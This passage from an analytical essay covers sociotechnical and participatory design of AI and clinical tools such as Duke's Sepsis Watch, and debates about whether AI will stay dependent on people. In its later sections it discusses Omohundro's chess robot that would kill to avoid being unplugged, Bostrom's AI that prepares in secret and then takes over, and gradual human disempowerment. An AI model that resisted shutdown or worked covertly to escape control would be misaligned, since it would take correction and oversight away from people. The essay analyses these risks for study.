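Herrmann warns that stopping an automated process completely can be risky if some of the people involved do not know. If a clerk stops the refund agent on Friday afternoon and tells nobody, customers may wait all weekend while the manager assumes the agent is running. An engineer who tests only whether the stop button works will miss this problem.

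The sociotechnical tradition's methods concentrate on the interests of people who work inside the system, and Herrmann thinks the tradition has paid too little attention to fairness for those outside. A refund process could suit the clerks and still be unfair to some customers. Herrmann therefore suggests adding a principle that would make fairness part of the values and responsibilities of the people inside.

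Some guidelines also conflict. Offering several outputs helps a user who is choosing a picture, but a shop that wants consistent decisions does not want an agent that gives three answers about whether a customer is owed money. A list that recommends both variance and accuracy leaves the designer to choose between them.

Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, want designers to work on four levels: the person with the AI, the organisation, the "ecosystem" of connected organisations and machines, and society. They adapt the old idea of joint optimisation by adding that the design should put human needs first. A designer who followed them would start by looking outside the shop, where the bank's fraud software might block the agent's payments or customers might send their own AI agents to claim refunds. At the level of society, the designer would find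 out what consumer law requires and whether customers accept being refused by a machine.

Xu and Gao argue that designing each part well does not guarantee that the whole will work. Their argument is supported by the robotaxis that blocked one another during San Francisco's power cut. But a shop cannot redesign a bank, let alone society. Xu and Gao leave open whether designers should try to shape the two highest levels or only take requirements from them, though most companies can realistically only take requirements.

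They also want people to keep final authority over decisions they share with AI, although this can make the decisions less accurate when the AI's judgments are better than people's.

*Advancing sociotechnical systems theory* (Ang, Sankaran and Liu, 2025) lists 34 principles for teams of people and intelligent robots, 26 adapted from earlier work and eight new. One new principle is to manage people's mental workload, which in the shop could mean counting how many difficult cases the clerk gets in a row. Another is that the robot's freedom to act should change with the task. Several of the older principles, including "adaptability", "incompletion" and "transitional", amount to much the same advice, which is to build something that people can change later. A list of 34 principles is also in some tension with one of its entries, Cherns's rule that designers should specify no more than is essential.

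### How much evidence there is

There is little evidence that any of these lists leads to better systems. Herrmann's sociotechnical rules have the firmest basis. Herrmann and two colleagues drew them from 17 earlier papers and checked them against 306 problems in 13 cases, from fields such as health care, manufacturing and education. This check shows that the rules cover problems people really have, but not that designers who follow them avoid those problems. Only one of the cases involved AI, and Herrmann added the advice about AI from other publications rather than from new cases.

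Xu and Gao offer only a framework, and say that their nine principles still need validation. Their self-described case study applies the framework to existing ideas about human-centred AI to produce a second framework, and involves no working system. Ang and colleagues observed the design of human-robot teams for three years and then judged the principles in discussion. Their experience may well have made the principles more practical, but they do not compare teams that used them with teams that did not.

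Developers may also rarely use such methods, even in projects whose whole purpose is safety. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a British research programme on the safety of AI and robots. Only one had used a method for understanding the wider work around the machine. Its researchers studied an AI system, already piloted in Copenhagen, at the Welsh Ambulance Service. They observed and interviewed people there and used what they learned to recommend how the service should use the system. A few other projects used methods for finding hazards in a whole system, such as a quarry or a factory cell with a collaborative robot.

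Many more of the 22 did consult users or other interested people, and some called their work human-centred on weaker grounds. One team used the term for software that predicts how a driver will take back control of a car. The team had involved users in the evaluation, but Preston and colleagues did not think this was enough, because the project as a whole did not start from the people and the work around the software. If the label can cover both kinds of project, comparing projects that use it with projects that do not would reveal little.

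Preston and colleagues also name projects that could have benefited from studying the wider work, such as one on robots for fruit farms. Its researchers listed hazards and rated their severity, but it was unclear whether they had considered the whole system, so they may have missed some hazards. The suspicion is reasonable, but Preston and colleagues do not identify a missed hazard or an accident that a wider study would have prevented.

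A better test would not be very hard to run. Twenty teams could build a refund agent from the same AI model and the same policy, and ten teams chosen at random would fill in an interdependence table first. The organisers could then count wrong refunds and minutes of staff time, and give every agent the same faults to see how quickly the clerk working with it recovered. DARPA's contest had 26 teams and one robot, so it mainly lacked random assignment of methods to teams.

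## Giving users and workers a part in development

An interdependence table is limited by the knowledge of the person who fills it in, who is usually an engineer. Some approaches therefore also change who does the designing. Their supporters argue on practical grounds that a nurse or a clerk knows things about the job that an engineer would not think to ask about, and on moral grounds that people ought to have a say over technology they work with every day. The practical argument is a version of the design claim, so results can count for or against it. A project could meet the moral aim by giving staff a say, even if output did not change.

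### Mumford's ETHICS method

Enid Mumford of Manchester Business School turned the Tavistock's ideas into a method for office computing. She called it ETHICS, for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems. A design group made up mostly of future users works through its 15 steps.

| Steps | What the design group does |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Asks why anything should change, sets the boundaries of the system, and describes how the work is done now |
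| 4–6 | Lists the main objectives, the tasks needed to meet them, and the information each task needs |
| 7 | Finds where the work tends to go wrong |
| 8 | Surveys the staff to compare what they want from their jobs with what they get |
| 9 | Considers what is likely to change in the next few years |
| 10 | Ranks the efficiency and job-satisfaction objectives in a single list |
| 11–12 | Compares ways of organising the work and the technical options, and picks the combination that best meets the list |
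| 13–15 | Designs the jobs in detail, introduces the system, and checks it against the objectives |

A manager who buys the computer before the group reaches steps 11 and 12 has already settled much of what the group is supposed to decide in them. The group's power also varies. Mumford distinguished between consulting staff, giving them representatives in the design group, and involving a whole department until it reaches a consensus.

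At Turner's Asbestos Cement, Mumford surveyed the sales office staff, who discussed the results among themselves and reorganised their work. This reportedly removed most of their problems with efficiency and job satisfaction, but there was no other office for comparison. She later worked with the Digital Equipment Corporation on XSEL, an expert system that helped sales staff put together computer orders. XSEL was one of the first AI products that users helped to design.

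ETHICS lost support in the 1980s, when recession pushed companies to cut costs and, later, to adopt lean production. The method was easy to cut because it took staff away from their desks for months. Mumford produced a quicker version, but by 2000 she was publicly asking whether sociotechnical design was an unfulfilled promise.

### Union projects in Scandinavia

Under ETHICS, management invites staff to take part and can withdraw the invitation. A group of Scandinavian researchers thought workers needed their own source of power, so they went to the unions.

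In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began working with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped to invent object-oriented programming. Union members studied the planning and control systems their employers were introducing and worked out what they wanted from those systems. Nygaard's team had first planned to write reports, but decided instead to count whatever the unions did because of the project as its result. Later agreements gave workers the right to information about new computer systems and to elect "data shop stewards". Sweden and Denmark soon had similar projects.

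Much of this early work helped unions respond to systems that somebody else had designed. In the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, the Nordic graphic workers' unions and a team of researchers tried to specify their own system for laying out newspaper pages. Technical descriptions meant little to the typographers, so the team built mock-ups from plywood, paper and cardboard boxes, and the typographers used them to simulate laying out a page. This let them show skills they would have struggled to describe. The knowledge engineers whom Forsythe studied missed this kind of knowledge because they relied on interviews.

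A Stockholm newspaper tried a product based partly on UTOPIA's specifications, but the product was not a commercial success. The mock-ups had more influence, and software designers around the world adopted early prototypes and sessions with users, usually without involving unions. In 1994 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued that the projects had changed ordinary Scandinavian workplaces much less than their reputation suggested. Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977, which gave employees a right to be involved in designing systems for planning and controlling their work, proved more durable than the software.

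### How clinicians shaped Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch, the Duke program whose nurses did extensive "repair work", is one of the best-documented cases of staff helping to design a machine-learning tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat but often find hard to recognise. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, trace the project to a proposal that Duke's frontline clinicians made in October 2015, so future users were involved before the tool existed.

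Earlier automatic alerts at Duke had worn out the staff without improving patients' outcomes. Clinicians decided that the new sepsis alerts should go to a nurse on the rapid response team, who already cared for deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, instead of to the emergency department. They also chose the working definition of sepsis and helped set the alert threshold, with a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour per nurse. They were willing to accept a model whose predictions could not be explained if it raised fewer false alarms, because treatment is largely the same whatever the cause of the sepsis.

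The app changed as nurses tried it. Its designers had planned a dashboard to display risk scores, but ended up with a tool for managing the work. The first version had a "snooze" setting that hid a patient for 12 hours. The designers removed it in the second version so that every patient stayed visible.

Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018. The model updates each patient's risk every hour. On a typical day before the launch, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk. The nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency doctor in charge. The nurse moves the patient to a treatment list only if the doctor agrees that it is probably sepsis, and then follows up to make sure the staff complete the recommended tests and treatments.

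### What the nurses had to add

The nurses had to work out for themselves how to make those phone calls, because two years of planning had not settled it. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Before Sepsis Watch, the two groups had hardly dealt with each other. Some doctors did not know who was calling, and a few worried that ignoring a warning could get them sued. The nurses learned to cover several patients from the same part of the department in one call and to avoid calling during shift changes. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, and others mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had read it.

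Doctors also asked the nurses why a patient's score was high, but the nurses could not answer because the model gave no reasons. Some nurses did not feel confident enough to call until more information appeared in the record, and the delay used up part of the early warning.

Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, point out that this kind of work by nurses is often hidden and undervalued. Duke recognised some of it by making "Sepsis Watch nurse" a role with its own training, and the nurses whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed were proud of the role. A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders oversaw the program and had to approve every change. After complaints, nurses no longer had to phone about patients if doctors had already started treating them or had clearly ruled out sepsis.

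The doctors liked Sepsis Watch less than the nurses did. One complained that whenever they ordered a blood culture, they got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later about an infection they had already considered. Lack of involvement may be part of the reason, since only one of the seven doctors had helped to develop the program, compared with three of the eight nurses. A simpler explanation is that the program interrupted the doctors, while the nurses got interesting work from it.

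Duke was also partly trying to win people over. The team always called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used the words "artificial intelligence" in its communications or presentations. That may have been good tactics, but it is an odd way to treat design partners. Some doctors later said they needed to know how the model reached its predictions.

Sendak and colleagues estimate that all this work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or four people working full-time for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped.

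### Did patients do better?

Elish's view that Sepsis Watch dramatically improved results for patients goes further than the public evidence. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report*, the hospital's compliance with a Medicare standard for treating sepsis within three hours doubled after the launch. But in the baseline that Sendak and colleagues published, 51% of patients already received all three of the listed items in time. That rate can't double, so the report must refer to a different measure or different patients.

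Better compliance with a treatment standard does not necessarily reduce deaths. When Medicare introduced the sepsis care standard nationally, hospitals tested more patients for lactate, a warning sign in the blood, but short-term deaths among patients with suspected sepsis did not fall. HIMSS, a health-technology association, reports that Sepsis Watch cut deaths from sepsis at Duke by 31%, but it gives no method or comparison group and uses the figure to promote its own scheme for rating hospitals' record systems.

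A registered trial has not settled the matter. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as completed with 32,003 patients, all in one group, and gives no results. Duke had considered assigning patients at random but feared that the small team of trained nurses would change how they treated both groups once they knew the tool. Without a control group, even good results would not show how much was due to the model rather than the phone calls, training and weekly reports introduced with it.

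*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a before-and-after study at UC San Diego, offers some support. It reports lower mortality with an alert that also went to nurses first. Nurses passed along about 55% of the alerts, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the predictions of Duke's model at another health system, but a hospital that buys the model still has to find someone to make the calls.

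### A pack of cards for finding problems early

Few organisations can spend 8,000 hours. In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka offer health and social care staff a much less time-consuming workshop built around 11 printed cards. Each card covers one way a machine-learning tool can clash with the work around it.

| Stage of care | Cards |
|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data Inconsistencies; Poor Environmental Conditions; Data Restrictions |
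| Interpreting the output | Hidden Predictors; Mismatched Objectives; Decision Point Disconnect |
| Starting care | Insufficient Causal Information; Value Conflicts |
| Several stages | Disrupted Workflows; Limited Understanding; Additional Labor |

The front of each card has a title, a definition and an icon. The back has an example from health or social care and discussion questions. Several of the titles fit what happened at Duke. "Additional Labor" describes the nurses' calls, and "Disrupted Workflows" describes how the doctors saw those calls.

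In the first half of a session, participants pass the cards round, discuss whether each problem could affect their own tool, and place it on a chart by how likely and how severe it is. In the second half, small groups work on the most serious problems. Each group sketches eight possible solutions in eight minutes, then reads a list of ready-made solutions on the back of the worksheet and combines the best into a plan.

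Reinmund and colleagues tried an earlier version, without the sketching, with 26 people at two English organisations that had machine-learning projects under way. Ten people from an adult social services department covered all 11 cards in 105 minutes. The other 16, from a network of GP practices, had less time. They discussed only three cards in 47 minutes and did not reach the second half.

Participants valued hearing from people in other jobs. A data analyst in social services had tended to think "it's just the tech", and learned from a manager that social workers were already swamped with reports. Their director realised how much data sharing the project would need. Two colleagues later said they had taken the proposed solutions to other meetings. At the GP network, someone responsible for introducing the tool sat down for the first time with the clinicians who used it, and was surprised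 by how much they criticised it.

The director complained that choosing from a ready-made list "stifled" creative thinking, so Reinmund and colleagues added the sketching, which they have not yet tested in a workshop. People also disagreed about what "severe" meant, with some thinking of the project's success and others of the organisation's reputation. Non-technical staff found some of the wording abstract. An interviewee at the GP network saw little use in discussing problems without planning what to do about them, because it "got everyone riled up and then went away".

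Only 11 of the 26 participants gave interviews, and none of the GP network's frontline clinicians did. The researchers ran the sessions themselves and had known both organisations for years, which may have made the feedback more favourable. There was no comparison group and no long-term follow-up. The trial suggests that a couple of hours with the cards can teach managers and data staff something about each other's work, but it doesn't show that their tool will work better as a result. The cards were written for predictive tools and may need new examples for generative AI.

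### What workers want AI agents to do

A workshop reaches a couple of dozen people, but Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) to find out what workers across the American economy want from AI agents. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Respondents rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs, after considering whether they enjoyed those tasks and feared for their jobs. Separately, 52 AI specialists judged what agents could do at the time.

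On average, workers rated their desire for full automation above the midpoint of a five-point scale for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, this was true of only 17.1% of tasks, and several respondents wanted help with the tedious parts of the job but not with creating content.

The survey also used a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1, the agent does the task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input, and H3 is an equal partnership. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and H5 was the most common only for editors. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the specialists thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter.

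The survey question behind these levels asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which depends partly on what AI can do. A worker who answered H4 may have wanted to stay involved, or may just have doubted that the agent could do the task with less help. Shao and colleagues treat the levels as what workers desire, and expect friction as AI improves. But among respondents who expressed worries about AI, distrust of its accuracy was about twice as common as fear of losing a job. If distrust is the main reason workers chose high levels, they may become happier to step back as agents improve. The averages are also based on few people, with at most about eight ratings per task.

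The survey matched start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large American investor, with the tasks they aim to automate. In 41% of these matches, workers were not keen to hand over the task. Shao and colleagues call this a critical mismatch. But workers did want the task automated in the other 59%, so it would be fairer to say that investors take little notice of workers' wishes than that they go against them.

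Later work suggests that the preference for staying involved has lasted. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents trusted AI agents working alone less (3.02 out of 5) than human workers (3.41) or people and AI together (3.43). Those who trusted AI more also wanted more automation. *JobBench* (2026) uses the Stanford data to test AI agents on 130 tasks from 35 professions, all based on duties that workers most want to delegate. For reporters, these include checking facts against several sources. If developers compete for high scores on the test, workers' preferences could influence what agents become good at, but workers would still have no say in what their employers did with the time saved.

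### Asked late and about small things

Critics mainly complain that participation in AI projects comes too late, that nobody pays for it, and that it does not affect the decisions that matter. The GP network is an example of the first complaint, since its clinicians were already using the tool by the time they could tell the people in charge what was wrong with it.

Mona Sloane and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that machine learning already depends on a great deal of unrecognised participation. Someone who clicks on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human may be labelling data for a company without pay. They also warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look fair without giving them any control over it. Staff who attend a design workshop are usually paid for their time, but they may still have to catch up on their other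 work afterwards.

The third complaint is the best supported. In 2023 Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly consulted people on limited matters and seldom gave them power over the main design decisions. The review of 96 publications described earlier found similarly that experts hardly ever helped to make such decisions. Warehouse workers and benefit claimants are unlikely to be given that role if professionals with sought-after knowledge rarely are.

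Duke is an exception, since clinicians there started the project and chose who would get the alerts. But the team that Sendak and colleagues describe included no patients, and neither did the card workshops. Limited consultation can still be useful. Dropping the calls about patients already in treatment was a small change that spared busy doctors pointless interruptions. Consultation becomes a problem when an organisation presents small changes as proof that people agreed to the large ones.

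### Models built far from the workplace

A hospital or shop that buys an assistant based on a general-purpose model can't compare technical options, as Mumford's design groups could, or train the model on its own data, as Duke did with its patients. The developer trained the model for millions of users in thousands of occupations, and no design group could represent them all. People could still help write general rules for such a model, but a rule like "be useful to nurses" is too vague to build from, and a more specific one like "never phone at shift change" is of no use to a law firm.

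In 2024, Harini Suresh and colleagues proposed an intermediate layer in which organisations in one field, such as health care, would jointly develop shared data, standards and rules for using general models, with the people affected taking part. A body representing a whole country's clinics might have more influence over a large AI company than a single clinic, which has little. One of the social services staff in the card trial had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale, that solving some difficulties depends on another organisation with more say and nothing to gain.

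Others hope for participation at deployment, when an organisation decides how to use a model it did not build. Much of what made Sepsis Watch usable lay outside the model, in decisions about who got the alerts, how many they got, and what happened next. An employer that brings in a general-purpose agent can let its staff make similar decisions, including what the agent may do without asking and who answers for its mistakes. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) argues that surveys of workers' preferences mostly cover what people want AI to do, rather than the authority and accountability that a deployment creates, which workers have to live with. This participation is limited because staff can change the instructions but not the model. If the supplier replaces the model, they may have to start again.

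### Bargaining and legal rights

Managers can consult workers and then ignore their views, which is the argument for the Scandinavian approach of giving workers rights they can enforce. The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and obliged studios to tell writers when material they were given had been produced by AI. Although the writers did not design the technology, they won control over whether to use it, which most participatory projects do not offer.

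German law gives works councils, which are elected by employees, a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an outside expert without first proving that it needs one. The EU's AI Act is weaker because it does not require the consent of workers or their representatives. Once its postponed duties apply, employers will have to inform both groups before using a high-risk system at work.

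Bargaining has drawbacks too. In the East Midlands mines, the union's deal on special pay helped break up the equal-pay teams. A union may also defend a task that a machine does better, or a human check that makes decisions worse. Rights of this kind protect people who have an employer to bargain with, but they do little for a patient whose risk score is wrong or a contractor abroad who labels the training data.

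## Does the argument hold for systems that need fewer people?

Workers can bargain over a machine because their employer still needs them. As AI takes over more of the work, it matters whether some people will always be needed. Johnson and Verdicchio think they will, because every machine's goals and abilities come from choices that people made. This is their main support for the forecast claim, that future AI will still depend on human decisions and work.

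### Tracing a machine back to its designers

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that a robot's goal always traces back to the choice of a human designer, however many machines come in between. A programmer may have supplied the goal. In a more futuristic case another machine did, but a person or yet another machine designed that one, and so on.

Johnson and Verdicchio treat abilities in the same way. A robot cannot pull a trigger unless it has a part that can pull and an instruction in its memory that moves the part. The instruction may have come from machine learning instead of typing, but it has to be there. They write that anyone who thinks otherwise believes in magic. In *AI Anxiety*, they accept that human decisions become more distant from a machine's operations as AI develops, and insist only that people must have made those decisions at some point.

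They conclude that people who release a robot that can hurt others are responsible for the consequences, because releasing it is a human act. They also conclude that fear of a machine breaking free of its limits is misdirected, because designers set those limits. The second conclusion needs much stronger support than the first. A careless choice years ago may be enough to make somebody responsible, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody can stop the machine today.

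### The robot dog and the child

In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. In one of his examples, a robot dog called AIBO learns by trial and error that its battery lasts longer if it gallops, and then gallops into a small child. Matthias considered this unforeseeable, so he thought it would be unjust to blame anyone.

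Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the dog the goal of saving power, and the ability to gallop, should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. In their view, nobody seems to be at fault only because Matthias leaves the designers' decisions out of the story. They are right about this dog. Its designers needed to foresee only that a robot moving around a home might meet a child, not that it would gallop, and they could have tested it with a doll.

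The case would be harder if the robot dog's designers had included obstacle avoidance and tested it thoroughly, and the dog later learned a movement that briefly hid obstacles from its camera. Somebody would still have decided to sell a robot that keeps learning in the customer's home, but that decision might have been reasonable. Under Johnson and Verdicchio's rule, those who release the machine answer for it, so they would pay for the child's treatment. Product liability law often works roughly this way, without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless. But Matthias was asking who deserves blame. Tracing the dog back to its designers identifies people who could have acted differently, but we would need a further argument to show that they should have done so.

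The reply to Matthias is still useful because it directs attention to the people who made the important decisions. Without it, investigators might find nobody to blame, or might blame whoever was nearest, as in a moral crumple zone.

### The chess robot and the superintelligence

Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Its designers express this goal as a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome. Omohundro concluded that if somebody tried to unplug the robot, it would kill to protect itself, because an unplugged robot wins no games and the rule gives murder no negative score. He also concluded that it would break into computers to get computing power and rob banks to get money for chess books.

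Johnson and Verdicchio respond by asking, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To play chess, a robot has to detect the position of the pieces and move them. To stab somebody, it would also need sensors that could locate the victim's vital organs, an arm that could handle a knife, and software to guide the arm. Somebody would have had to add these, because chess doesn't require them.

They also object to the word "self-protection" as a metaphor taken from living things. This objection is weaker, because Omohundro's reasoning applies to any program that compares outcomes and gives a low score to those in which somebody has switched it off, even if the program has no survival instinct.

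In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes an AI that keeps improving its own ability to improve, prepares in secret, and attacks humanity once it is too strong to need secrecy. Johnson and Verdicchio object that this scenario assumes AI could run without people to maintain its physical and social infrastructure. They compare it to a stock exchange where trading bots carry on after everyone has lost interest in making money and the companies that issued the shares no longer exist.

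The comparison suits a stock exchange better than a power station, because shares have value only while people honour them, whereas a generator produces electricity whether or not anybody values it. Robots cannot yet maintain all the power stations, chip factories and cables that AI relies on, so an AI that got rid of people today would soon stop working. Better robots could change that. Until then, a dangerous AI might need human workers without being under their control.

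### Learned behaviour and general tools

According to Johnson and Verdicchio, anyone who read a Roomba's program and found no operation for calculating the square root of 2 could be sure that the Roomba would never calculate it.

This test fails for a language model that can write and run programs. The developers chose the training data, the training method and the kinds of answer to reward. Training then adjusted billions of numbers, and no engineer wrote a separate instruction for each thing the model can do. The code that runs the model may contain nothing about the square root of 2, but the model can write a program to calculate it when a user asks.

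Johnson and Verdicchio did allow for learning. They describe a Google experiment in which robot arms learned to open a door. The computers controlling the arms added small random changes to each attempt and kept the movements that worked best. The engineers chose the arm and the task but not the movements, so the results stayed within narrow limits. A language model also stays within the limits of its program and hardware, but those limits rule out very little.

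Machines can now act on more things, too. An agent with general computer access can use a browser, send messages and run software. Microsoft's Twitter bot could not learn to use internet banking, but an agent with its user's password can use it without any component built for banking. The agent can also ask or pay people to do things it cannot. Omohundro's robot would still need an arm to stab anyone, but it would not need one to break into a computer.

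Johnson and Verdicchio could rightly point out that somebody decided to give the agent its access. But nobody can now infer from a list of the machine's parts what it will not do, and that inference was the reassuring part of their argument. Models given a game or a task have sometimes acted outside its intended bounds.

A machine can reach a goal by unexpected means without having anything comparable to human freedom, which Johnson and Verdicchio thought would require a radical breakthrough. They mention that AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, made moves that surprised its creators. Those moves were harmless because the program could only place stones on a board.

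The step they called futuristic, in which one machine designs another, is also much closer than it was in 2017. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 458* (2026) that developers might soon be able to build an AI system that can develop its own successor. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a system, but it can also observe progress towards one closely.

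A chain of machines designing machines would still lead back to people, but we could infer less and less about the latest machine from their original choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each model designs the next and has a 5% chance of giving it a harmful goal that nobody intended. If nobody checks, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is about 40%. If people examine every new model and catch four out of five harmful goals before the next generation, the chance that at least one gets through falls to just under 10%. People started the chain in both cases, but the risk is lower in the second because they also checked each model, which starting the chain does not guarantee.

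### Dependence and control

A system depends on people if it would stop or get worse without their work. People control it if they can change what it does in time for the change to matter. Dependence and control often go together, but not always. A bank run consists of customers withdrawing their money, yet no single customer can stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses bank runs to show how a belief can become true because people hold it, since a sound bank can fail when enough customers expect it to. The people who clean and charge robotaxis are likewise necessary to the fleet, but they do not decide where the cars go.

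*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause lasting catastrophe, describes control more exactly, as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. Institutions might hand over one decision after another, each for sensible reasons, and together these changes could remove that ability even while people keep their formal authority. The analysis does not treat this outcome as automatic, since people can rely heavily on AI without losing their influence.

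Johnson and Verdicchio partly agree. At the end of *AI Anxiety* they write that people's decisions can lead to "inadequately bounded" AI that can go out of control, and that this is already a real possibility for some systems. People may be able to switch such AI off, but the more they depend on it, the greater the consequences will be. For example, if a hospital has dismissed its booking clerks and then switches off its booking agent, it will have nobody to book appointments.

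Johnson and Verdicchio concede that careless decisions can produce AI that escapes control, which removes much of their disagreement with the writers they criticise. If this can happen, it is reasonable to fear both the AI and the carelessness. Their advice to "follow the humans" helps a worried reader find out whom to question, but it doesn't necessarily give the reader less to worry about.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

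Anthropic is a good place to look for change because it uses its AI models to help build the next ones. In October 2026 it reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

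These figures partly fit the forecast claim, since human work has changed rather than disappeared. But they also show how cursory that work could become. An engineer who spent an eight-hour day reviewing code would now have less than 11 minutes for each batch the size of an engineer's daily contribution in 2024. Other models can help with the review, and some code needs little attention, but a person who nominally reviews everything may still have read only a small part of it.

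In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The company may also have given Claude the easiest projects first, in which case the share could grow more slowly from now on. Still, such a fast rise gives little support to the idea that only people can lead a large, fixed portion of research.

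"Under human supervision" could describe a researcher who reads every result and often changes the plan, or one who approves a finished report. Johnson and Verdicchio could point to a human decision in both cases. Judging how much control the researcher has would require knowing how often they stop or redirect a project and whether they catch the mistakes that matter.

### A discovery with disputed origins

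A scientific result Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to measure people's contribution. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found what the company described as a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes.

CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that Anthropic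 said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

Even if everyone involved is being truthful, the answer depends on what counts as a contribution. The agents worked for a total of nearly 20,000 hours, so they did almost all of the searching, measured by time. But biologists had already collected and sequenced the DNA. If a person also told the agents to look for something like CRISPR, that instruction might have taken a minute to write and still have ruled out nearly everything else they could have looked for. As of early October, the function of the enzymes was unknown, so judging the importance of the find required more work.

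Counting only the search would repeat a habit Forsythe saw in AI laboratories, where engineers did not count routine and social tasks as work. But counting everything would make the human share large for any discovery, since people must build a DNA database before anyone can search it. Neither method is much use for tracking change over time.

An experiment could help show how much the discovery depended on human guidance. Biologists who knew of no unpublished result could write the agents' instructions, and the organisers could record every message people sent the agents afterwards. The organisers could then repeat the search with vaguer instructions. If agents with no particular target still found the same enzymes, human guidance would explain less of the discovery than Mestre suspects.

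### If institutions no longer need people

Three papers from 2025 give different accounts of what happens as AI does more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the most pessimistic of the three, starts from the fact that human institutions run on human work, which Johnson and Verdicchio also stress. It argues that this dependence is a large part of why those institutions treat people as well as they do.

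Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They have reason to fund schools because they need educated workers, and reason not to push soldiers too far because soldiers can refuse orders. Companies need staff, who then spend their wages on what companies sell. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, while consumer spending makes up about 70%. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. But the need for their labour may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labour.

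If AI did the work instead of people, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil and can use that money to keep its elites and army loyal.

This can happen without any AI planning a takeover. Each company or ministry hands decisions to AI because its rivals are doing so. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI to advise them on which to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Attempts to help may also create new weaknesses. State support for people who have lost their jobs to AI, for example, makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

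Kulveit and colleagues look closely at the people in the system and are more afraid of AI than Johnson and Verdicchio are. Both groups think human participation is important, but Johnson and Verdicchio expect it to last, while Kulveit and colleagues see it as a protection that competition is likely to remove.

That protection may not be the only one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needed its people for nearly everything besides oil, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that hardly needed them.

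Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They describe changes that reinforce each other, whereas he expects some changes to provoke resistance that slows or reverses them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, but they may underestimate how often people change the rules of such a competition. On the other hand, Jedlička allows for futures that branch, reverse or change suddenly, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his view.

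### Control as ordinary work

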